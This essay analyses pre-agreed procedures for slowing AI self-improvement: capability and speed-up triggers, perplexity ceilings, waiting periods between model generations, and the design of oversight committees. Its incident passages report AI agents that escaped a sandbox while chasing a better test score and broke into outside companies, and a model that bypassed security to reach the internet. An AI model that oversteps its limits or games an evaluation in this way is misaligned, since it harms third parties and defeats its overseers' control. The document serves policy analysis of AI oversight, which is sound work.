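# Agreements between AI developers and pre-agreed procedures as a check on runaway AI self-improvement

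## What the check is for and why it is agreed in advance

AI companies now use their own systems to do part of the work of building the next ones. If that work came to need fewer and fewer people, each generation could take less time to build than the one before, and the people nominally in charge could lose the ability to test, understand or stop what they were making. One proposed check is for developers to agree in advance on a procedure that specifies which event will stop or slow the work, who will give the order, and what obligations rival companies will then have to one another. The procedure might be written into a company's policy, assigned to a committee with power over training, set out in a contract between competitors, or some combination of these.

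The idea concerns frontier developers, the handful of firms that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They include Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), OpenAI and Google. Anthropic called for a brake of this kind in June 2026. The Next Web pointed out in *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* that the necessary parts did not exist. Labs could not confirm that rivals had stopped, there was no agreed threshold for "too fast", and nobody had the authority to call a halt.

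### AI that helps and AI that replaces

The check would restrain recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. The process is called "full" when it needs no humans. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explosion need not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the process may run short of something it needs, such as chips or data.

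People use the term "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two economists surveyed these uses. Some people apply the term to any feedback from models to model-building, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to fully autonomous development. Recursive self-improvement began a while ago under the loosest definition but has not begun under the strictest. A promise to stop "at recursive self-improvement" therefore commits nobody to anything until someone specifies which definition applies.

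For a check on AI self-improvement, the important question is who makes the research decisions. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model fails at long tasks. She decides the problem is worth a month, has an AI system write the code and run the tests, then reads the results and decides whether to believe them. The AI is helping her, however much of the work it does. It replaces her when it chooses the problem, judges the results and builds them into its own successor. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark place today's Claude between these cases. They write that it can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them at choosing what to aim at.

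As long as people make the choices and check the work, they limit the pace of AI self-improvement, because a process can go no faster than its slowest steps allow (in computing this is Amdahl's law). At Anthropic, Claude already writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck. The delay will irritate a company in a hurry, but review also gives people a chance to notice that something has gone wrong. Without people in the process, the supply of computing power sets the pace, and Favaro and Clark worry that the rare misbehaviour of present models could compound as models build their successors.

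Anthropic's chief executive draws the line in the same place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he does not ask for limits on AI assistance itself. One of the speed limits, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains, is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build the next one. The line is less firm than it sounds, though, because a researcher who approves whatever the system proposes still counts as a human in the process, and staffing figures will not show whether researchers are really reviewing the proposals.

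### How far the loop has closed

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The 80% figure measures only who wrote the code, and a person may have made every decision behind it.

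Research judgement is more relevant. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its own researchers had taken an unproductive detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that moment, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 chose better 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human went wrong in them, and on 127 others where the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The models seem to have made real progress at catching mistakes, but they are still well short of being able to judge what to work on.

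In September Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That figure depends on what the company counts as leading.

All of these figures come from a company reporting on itself. OpenAI's have the same limitation. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which OpenAI's daily AI spending for its median researcher rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August, but the chart doesn't show what that spending produced. Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the employee survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. By October, Anthropic's staff were saying in informal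 polls that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, provides a better measurement. It draws on eleven weeks of access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, and its very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Researchers still ran the work, mostly using AI as an assistant.

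Anthropic's own estimates had been rising towards that number. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 times in that for a later Haiku model. METR got a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic had not released, so outsiders who test only public models miss the fastest progress. According to Infobae, METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the gain, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

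Readers cannot settle those doubts because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that an account of what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but this creates a problem for any outside check, because some of the facts rivals would need to verify a slowdown would also help them race.

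Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this situation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives its two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic addressed the question in two documents a day apart, which Zinner (2026) compares in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On November 9 the company stated that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On November 10 it told prospective investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its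 overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. As Zinner observes, both statements can be true, but anyone who had relied on the first would have been surprised by the second.

Does a doubled pace mean that the loop now feeds itself? Cunningham and colleagues give that question an exact form. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of given ability, let $\dot{A}$ be the rate at which researchers improve it, and let $C$ be the capability of the models. An elasticity $\varepsilon$ is the percentage change in one quantity that a one-percent change in another brings about. Progress accelerates by itself, with no added people or chips, when

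$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The term on the left is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. In ordinary industries it is well below one because ideas get harder to find. The product beside it is the new part, and it represents the feedback loop in which better algorithms make more capable models, which then find better algorithms. If the sum stays below one, growth dies down unless someone keeps adding researchers or hardware.

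Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The self-improvement loop sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% since coding agents appeared, so the loop does not yet sustain itself, although they think it is getting stronger. The 9% estimate relies on reported gains of the kind METR distrusts.

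All of this is consistent with METR's finding. A loop at 9/15, or 0.6, of the critical strength turns each gain into a further gain three-fifths as large. Together with the original gain, these shrinking gains add up to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times the original. A company's pace can therefore double while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. A doubling is a warning that the loop is getting stronger, but it gives little indication of how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

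Mostly specialists discussed these questions until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, trying to score better on a security test, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its own model training. The incident showed a leading developer losing control of its systems, although no AI built a successor, and company heads began to discuss a slowdown in public.

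### Plans that go stale

A plan that is best today may no longer be attractive when the time comes to carry it out, a problem known as time inconsistency. A company might reasonably plan to look at the evidence later and stop if it has to, but by then it may no longer want to stop.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the problem its standard form in economics. In one of its examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But people can see that once the houses are built, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do, so they build, and the government pays, even though it has made no error and its aims have not changed. Let $\pi_2$ be the later policy and $x_1$ the earlier choice that other people make in expectation of it. A planner who looks ahead counts the influence of $\pi_2$ on $x_1$.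 When the later period comes, $x_1$ is already fixed, so the planner no longer counts that influence, and a different $\pi_2$ is best.

A developer faces the same problem as the government. It wants rivals to believe that it will stop at some danger mark, because rivals who believe this can more safely hold back too. But by the time it reaches the mark, the rivals have already decided whether to hold back, and the developer can't change that decision. The model that reached the mark is also likely to be the most useful one the company has ever had. The developer has investors to consider as well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* noted in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after their leaders spoke of slowing down. Continuing therefore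 looks like the best choice, and because the rivals could foresee all this, they had little reason to believe the promise.

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, began his account of self-binding with failures of will. His example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is Homer's Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will make him steer for the rocks. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast, stops their ears with wax, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. For Elster, people bind themselves when they make one decision now to make it more likely that they will carry out another later. The binding has to work through something in the outside world, not through resolve alone. By that standard, a published statement of good intentions hardly binds its author unless someone else can enforce it.

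Kydland and Prescott's planner still reasons soundly when its incentives change, whereas Ulysses expects his judgement to fail. A developer has to worry about both problems, particularly if a persuasive AI system is urging it to continue. Elster later became wary of extending the Ulysses comparison too far. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he stressed that people who write constitutions often bind others rather than themselves, and the same is true of a board whose stopping rule will bind its successors.

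Deciding early has a serious drawback, because people know least then, but waiting may not teach them much more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. If it takes four months to establish even that much, a company that waits for clear evidence will probably decide only after the threshold has been crossed.

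### Nobody wants to slow down alone

Competition gives a company a reason to agree on procedures in advance even if it fully trusts its future self. Each firm would rather slow down only if the others do too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of a commercial "race to the bottom". More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in which, according to Axios, they acknowledge that this pressure keeps any single lab from slowing down alone. Anthropic expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it thinks a lone pause would mostly change who is in front.

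This situation may be less bleak than a prisoner's dilemma, which is what it is usually called. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a firm would keep racing even if it were certain that its rivals had stopped. The companies claim that reliable assurance about their rivals would be enough for them to stop, but whether that is true depends on payoffs that their public statements do not settle. A company can act alone to some extent, and Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, but a voluntary delay by one company gives the others no reason to match it.

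Competing developers have reason to agree early because agreements take a long time to make. Anthropic points out that the inspection regimes for nuclear arms took decades to build, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Firms are also more likely to accept a rule that stops whoever reaches the threshold first if they don't yet know who that will be, since they all share the risk. Once the leader is known, that firm will refuse to sign because it can see that the rule would stop it.

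### What the designer has to settle

A credible pause, in Anthropic's words, must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The trigger comes first, because the other terms mean nothing without a stated condition, such as a test result or a measured speed-up, and a stated action that follows from it. Somebody then has to decide whether the condition has been met, and a company that judges its own case will do so when it has the most to lose from a "yes". The promise also has to be durable enough that the company cannot simply withdraw it once the condition is met.

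These measures could achieve little if only one firm adopts them and the others carry on, so the designer must next work out what rivals will promise one another. Competitors who agree to hold back their products run into competition law, so the designer must address legality separately. Each party also needs a way to check that the others have stopped.

By the time a trigger fires, the people deciding how to respond will very likely be consulting an AI that understands the research better than they do. A rule that tells them to stop regardless of the AI's advice protects them from manipulation, but a rule that tells them to proceed regardless could make them ignore a sound warning. The designer therefore has to specify in advance how much the advice may count. An override is a procedure for lawfully departing from the rule when it turns out to be wrong. It should be hard enough to use that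 people don't abandon the rule at the first temptation, but easy enough that they can depart from it once they see the danger.

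## Choosing what triggers the brake and what it stops

The trigger for the brake might be a dangerous-capability test result, a measured speed-up in research, the computing power a training run will use, an accident, or the passage of time. Any of these can go off late, go off when nothing is wrong, or leave a company room to argue that it has not gone off. The choice of what to stop is just as important, because a company can hold back a product while privately using its newest models to help build their successors.

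### What the companies have promised to watch for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published thresholds for self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI. Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, calls this the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten security around the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

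The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One applies once AI has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. The other applies once a system could fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost. The company responds by protecting the model more strongly against theft and reviewing the safety case before large-scale use inside Google and before release.

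OpenAI's "Critical" level comes closest to a brake, but its speed criterion would trigger late. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would bring as much progress as fifteen months did before, all before anyone could call the speed-up sustained.

Anthropic's threshold has so far led mainly to reports. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat after METR published its findings in November, McCandlish promised another report, along with new safety and security steps. Anthropic also delayed its next training run, but the newsletter Tech Trenches points out that the company had already publicly disclosed this delay in its share prospectus on October 26, about two weeks before it told investors that it had met the threshold.

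### Four kinds of evidence

Dangerous-capability tests give the most direct evidence. Evaluators set a model the tasks it would have to do in order to cause serious harm or replace a researcher, and the trigger fires if the model succeeds. But evaluators can test a model only after the developer has trained it. Tests also become less reliable over time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated and the main methods of auditing them to get worse. Pachocki adds that developers may not be testing today for the abilities that will appear next. False alarms are possible too, because success on a tidy task may not carry over to messier work. A daily user of coding agents complains in Tech Trenches that the newest Claude models often did worse on real code while Anthropic's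 benchmark scores climbed.

A measured speed-up in research is a more direct sign of what people fear, but it is a rate, and estimating it takes months of data. An estimate near the threshold is also easy to dispute. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. If the threshold is exactly two, a difference of a few hundredths can determine whether the company has to respond.

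METR's own October estimate has the same weakness. The headline figure was 1.9, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included the models of all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could choose a reasonable analysis that gave a lower figure, without having to lie.

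Anthropic's condition about the cause gives companies another way to avoid the trigger. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, though it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. OpenAI's progress also steepened sharply in 2026, and Pachocki attributes most of that to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. He may be right, but a rule that applies only when AI is the cause would let a company continue at the same dangerous speed if it could credit its human researchers. If the worry is that people can't keep up, speed alone should set off the trigger.

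The speed-up might also come too suddenly for a slope to show it in time. Pachocki describes how OpenAI's models had been attempting open mathematical problems for more than a year when the company moved to a stronger base model, and they abruptly began to solve one after another. He thinks research on training methods could have a similar run of breakthroughs as soon as 2027. A trigger that averages progress over several months would register such a jump only after much of it had happened.

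Computing power is the easiest quantity to count. A developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it begins, so a compute limit can trigger the brake before the model exists. But compute is only one input to AI progress. *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, a talk on how fast AI might advance, guesses that better software of all kinds drove about half of AI progress over the previous five years. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so a rule based on such growth would have missed it. A compute limit can also stop a large but unremarkable run, and a developer can avoid the limit by dividing a run into parts or moving effort into the training that follows the main run.

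Incidents are harder to explain away. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its most capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The company did not have to estimate a rate of progress to see the problem. But self-improvement could go a long way without causing an accident that anyone notices, and a company that monitors its systems badly will record fewer accidents. An incident trigger could also halt everything over a trivial escape from a badly configured test, and a company could blame a serious escape on the configuration. When Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, he stressed that no incident had prompted it, so a rule with only an incident trigger would have given the company no reason to delay.

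### Who has to prove what

A designer can remove some of this room for argument by deciding in advance whether work continues or stops when the evidence is unclear. METR's 95% interval for the benchmark speed-up at Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which neither establishes nor rules out a doubling. If a rule stops work only on evidence of danger, meaning that the whole interval lies above two, the developer could continue. If the rule instead permits work only on evidence of safety, meaning that the whole interval lies below two, the developer would have to stop.

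Evidence of safety usually takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers have one before training. In November Pachocki asked developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses the next level of models, on how to evaluate those models and how to "red-team" their safety cases, meaning to attack the arguments to find flaws.

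Amodei's proposed law combines the two approaches. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, developers would have to assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and again when they start using it internally. The authorities could block training or internal use if a model posed an unacceptable risk, which they would have to identify themselves. They could also block a model that reached a certain level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level. In that case, the developer would have to show that it had met the standards, and the authorities would not need to predict what the model would do.

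A developer writing a safety case before training cannot test the model, because it does not exist yet. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which stage of OpenAI's progress. The developer can describe how it will contain and monitor the model, and when it will abandon the run, but it can say much less about how the model will behave. After training it has better evidence, but it also has a finished model that people want to use and thieves want to steal. It therefore makes sense to require one safety case before training, based on containment, and another before internal use, based on tests of the model itself.

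Mowshowitz, the blogger who writes as thezvi, supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify one that a determined company could not game. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, alongside the policy it actually follows. If nobody specifies in advance what evidence of safety is enough, a strict reviewer can turn a requirement for evidence into a ban by refusing every case, while a lenient one can reduce it to paperwork by accepting every case. Anthropic's delayed training run already has this weakness. The company says it will postpone the start again if its safeguards still fall short in January, but, as Tech Trenches objects, it alone decides what counts as good enough.

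### A ceiling that rises

Companies could also agree to limit how capable a model may be, instead of monitoring how fast models improve. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman published on November 30, proposes to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would rise over time. Altman wrote in the accompanying post, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that they could increase as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable.

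Unusually, this proposal would apply even to a well-behaved model. Altman and Brockman argue that a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues the aims its makers intended, could still slip out of human control if people no longer understood what it was doing. A developer would therefore have to stop at the ceiling even if there had been no incident or failed test. It would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would centre on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why.

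The companies need a scale on which to mark the ceiling, and OpenAI's candidate is perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Developers test it on $n$ tokens of text that they kept out of its training. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then

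$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i .$$

A better predictor gets a lower score because it gives higher probabilities to the right tokens. Pachocki puts the score at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing striking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from about 37% to about 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a score somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68, although he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit they will not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One example he gives of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

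Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a trigger because it reflects better methods as well as bigger machines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers it for that reason but is unsure that it is exactly the right measure. Developers also track it during training, so they can see a limit approaching.

But a limit on perplexity would be easy to get round, as Pachocki's own list of its weaknesses shows. It misses improvements outside pretraining, the long opening stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay just above the agreed number and keep making its models more capable. Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Companies use different test texts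 and different training data, and OpenAI's published figures come from its internal codebase, which rivals can't use to test their own models. Finally, no model can reach zero, because text is not fully predictable, and nobody knows how low the score can go. As models approach the floor, smaller changes in perplexity will mean larger changes in ability, so a limit with evenly spaced steps would permit larger and larger jumps.

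Perplexity also does not measure the gap that Altman and Brockman want to limit, because a score for predicting code does not show how far a model's plans exceed what its supervisors can follow. The monitorability criterion gets closer and may be the more useful half of the proposal, but neither half can yet serve as a trigger. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Tech Trenches likewise found no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body in the essay of November 30.

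### Waiting before a new model builds the next

A waiting period can apply even if no one has found the model dangerous. Amodei announced on the same day as OpenAI's essay that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. The company may still use the model for safety and security research during that time, once it has judged the model safe for internal use. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation, and says Anthropic may lengthen the delay. Amodei calls the trial an experiment. He wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days whenever a model is significantly more capable than its predecessors,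 and Mynavi News reports that the responsible agency could extend the period.

The waiting period delays the step from one model generation to the next, which most other brakes don't affect. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, but this does little to slow self-improvement, because the models behind the acceleration that METR measured were unreleased. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Delaying the next training run does more to slow self-improvement, though the company is continuing small-scale research in the meantime. The waiting period doesn't affect sales, so it is cheap enough for a company with shareholders to accept.

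Earlier proposals for a fixed-length pause mostly involved a single halt. A 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the leading developers carried on. A government could instead commit to a one-month halt that begins when a panel of experts finds that rapid self-improvement has started, and use the month to negotiate rules. Unlike a single halt, a waiting period gives people time with every new model.

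### What a fixed wait does to a runaway

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. Suppose that the first generation of a self-improving AI takes 180 days to build and that each later generation takes two-thirds as long as the one before, because a better model is doing the work. The generations take 180 days, 120 days, 80 days and so on, and although the series never ends, its sum is finite:

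$$180 + 120 + 80 + \dots = \frac{180}{1-\tfrac{2}{3}} = 540 .$$

In theory, an unlimited number of generations fits into 540 days. This is the extreme case of a runaway, because no human procedure could have kept up by day 540.

Now add a wait of $w$ days after each generation, and suppose that nobody starts on the next one until the wait is over. The day on which the company clears generation $N$ for use in research is

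$$T_N = 540\left(1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^N\right) + Nw .$$

| Generation | Cleared with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 180 | day 194 | day 255 |
| 2 | day 300 | day 328 | day 450 |
| 3 | day 380 | day 422 | day 605 |
| 4 | day 433 | day 489 | day 733 |
| 5 | day 469 | day 539 | day 844 |
| 6 | day 493 | day 577 | day 943 |

With the 14-day wait, the company clears five generations by about day 539. With a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's proposed range, it clears two by day 450 and finishes training the third on day 530, but doesn't clear that model until day 605.

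The wait prevents the runaway because total building time never exceeds 540 days, while total waiting time grows by $w$ with every generation, without limit. However fast the research becomes, the company can complete at most one generation every $w$ days, or about 26 a year with a 14-day wait and about five a year with a 75-day wait. The wait also causes the least proportional delay while progress is slow. Fourteen days add only 8% to a generation that takes 180 days, but they nearly double the time for the seventh generation, which takes about 16 days to build.

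A real loop may never behave like this series. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that self-improvement might explode, might raise the pace by some multiple, or might fizzle out. The talk on takeoff speeds says that the need to retrain models from scratch is one of the things that might prevent a dramatic acceleration. If every model takes at least a month to train, a runaway in finite time is already impossible, and the wait only slows progress. A fixed wait therefore protects against the worst case and causes a modest delay if the worst case never comes.

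### What the wait leaves open

The rule limits the number of generations but not their size. Twenty-six generations a year is still fast. If each one doubled some measure of ability, that measure would increase about 67 million-fold in a year, compared with 32-fold for five generations. A developer facing a long wait would also have a reason to save up improvements and combine them into one large jump. A series of small upgrades, none of which counts as "significantly more capable", might never trigger the wait. A ceiling on capability would limit the size of the jumps, which is a good reason to combine OpenAI's idea with Amodei's, if someone can find a workable scale for measuring capability.

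A bigger gap is that Anthropic's trial restricts only the new model, so the company's researchers can go on building the next generation with the previous model. In the illustration, the previous model works at two-thirds of the new one's speed, so each day of waiting delays the next generation by only a third of a day. A 14-day wait delays it by less than five days, and a 75-day wait delays it by 25 days. By day 540, the company has finished training seven models under the 14-day rule, compared with five if all work on the next generation had stopped during the waits. Under the 75-day rule, it has finished four instead of three.

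As each generation takes less time to build, older models can eventually build the next one before the wait is over, so the limit of one generation per wait no longer holds. A fixed wait still rules out infinitely many generations in a finite time, because during any one waiting period the company can use only models that it finished before the period began, and those models work at a limited speed. But the number of generations per period can keep growing. To restore the limit, the rule would have to stop all work on the next generation during the wait, whichever model does it. This would be a far greater burden on the company, and Anthropic has not offered it.

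The exemption for safety work is sensible because people learn what a new model is like by working with it, and Amodei wants the wait partly to give researchers time for that. But the same experiment can often advance both safety and capabilities. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt, and that Amodei's essay does not provide for anyone to check the 14 days, log which jobs used the new model, or publish the log. Amodei does suggest that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but without a log the evaluator would have little evidence to use. The newsletter also quotes Amodei's own warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

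Two weeks is also short for the examination the wait is meant to allow. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside the company. METR gave its verdict on the models the company had in mid-July about sixteen weeks after mid-July. Quick checks for obviously dangerous behaviour could fit into 14 days, but an investigation like METR's would need most of the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law, and could take longer. The agency could extend the wait, but each time someone would have to judge that people do not yet understand the model well enough.

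## Deciding who decides: boards and oversight committees

A company could leave that judgement to its chief executive, but a chief executive usually has a lot to lose from a stop. The usual alternative is an oversight committee, inside or outside the company, with defined power to approve, delay or stop the training or use of a model. Such a committee may still be unable to stop anything in practice. Its power depends largely on whether its decisions are binding, who can replace its members, what information they receive, how they vote, and what happens if they fail to decide.

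### Advice or a veto

A company can easily set up an advisory committee and then ignore it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that an ethics board usually cannot force a company's directors to do anything, so its influence depends on how seriously the directors take risk. Their example is Axon, which makes Taser stun guns. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project, but the members could resign only once, and their departure left the company without a working board.

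Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta can comply at little cost by restoring or deleting a post. An order to stop training a frontier model would cost a company far more, giving it far more reason to resist.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which prevents failures before or as they happen, from oversight, which mostly means watching what others do and responding to it. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. A committee that receives safety reports is therefore doing oversight, and it gains some control if it can also order a training run to end. To slow self-improvement, that power must cover models the company uses only internally.

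### Who picks the members and what they get to see

If a chief executive can replace a committee's members, the committee can veto a decision only when the chief executive will tolerate the veto. The company's choice of members can also cause problems, as it did when Google picked an outside advisory council on AI in 2019. Some of its choices met strong opposition, and Google shut the council down a week after announcing it. Committee members are harder to remove if they serve fixed terms and the company can dismiss them only for stated reasons. Members could also choose their own successors, which would protect them from the company but leave them answerable to almost nobody.

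Independent members still need information. Schuett and colleagues note that many directors work part-time and rely on what managers tell them, so the managers a committee is supposed to restrain often control what it knows. The committee's rules could entitle it to see raw test results, speak to researchers in private and commission its own tests. It could also hear directly from an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor working inside the company.

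The members must also understand what they see. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight means little unless the overseer knows the system well enough to detect its failures. A committee of distinguished people who cannot understand a safety case will tend to accept the most confident-sounding explanation, which in future may come from an AI.

### When the committee cannot decide

Suppose a committee of ten splits five to five on whether a company may continue training a model. The outcome then depends on the default. Training continues if a majority is needed to stop it, and stops if a majority is needed to continue it.

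A simple calculation shows how often this could matter. Suppose that each member is equally likely to vote either way and that they vote independently. The chance of a tie is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{5}}{2^{10}} = \frac{252}{1024} \approx 25\% .$$

The default decides all of those cases. It matters even more if the rules require seven votes for a decision instead of six.

| Rule | Votes to stop needed to end training | Chance that training stops |
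|---|---|---|
| Continues unless 7 vote to stop | 7 | 17% |
| Continues unless 6 vote to stop | 6 | 38% |
| Stops unless 6 vote to continue | 5 | 62% |
| Stops unless 7 vote to continue | 4 | 83% |

Real committee members talk to each other, and clear evidence would lead most of them to the same conclusion. The default matters most when the evidence is unclear, which is likely to be the usual case for a trigger based on the speed of research.

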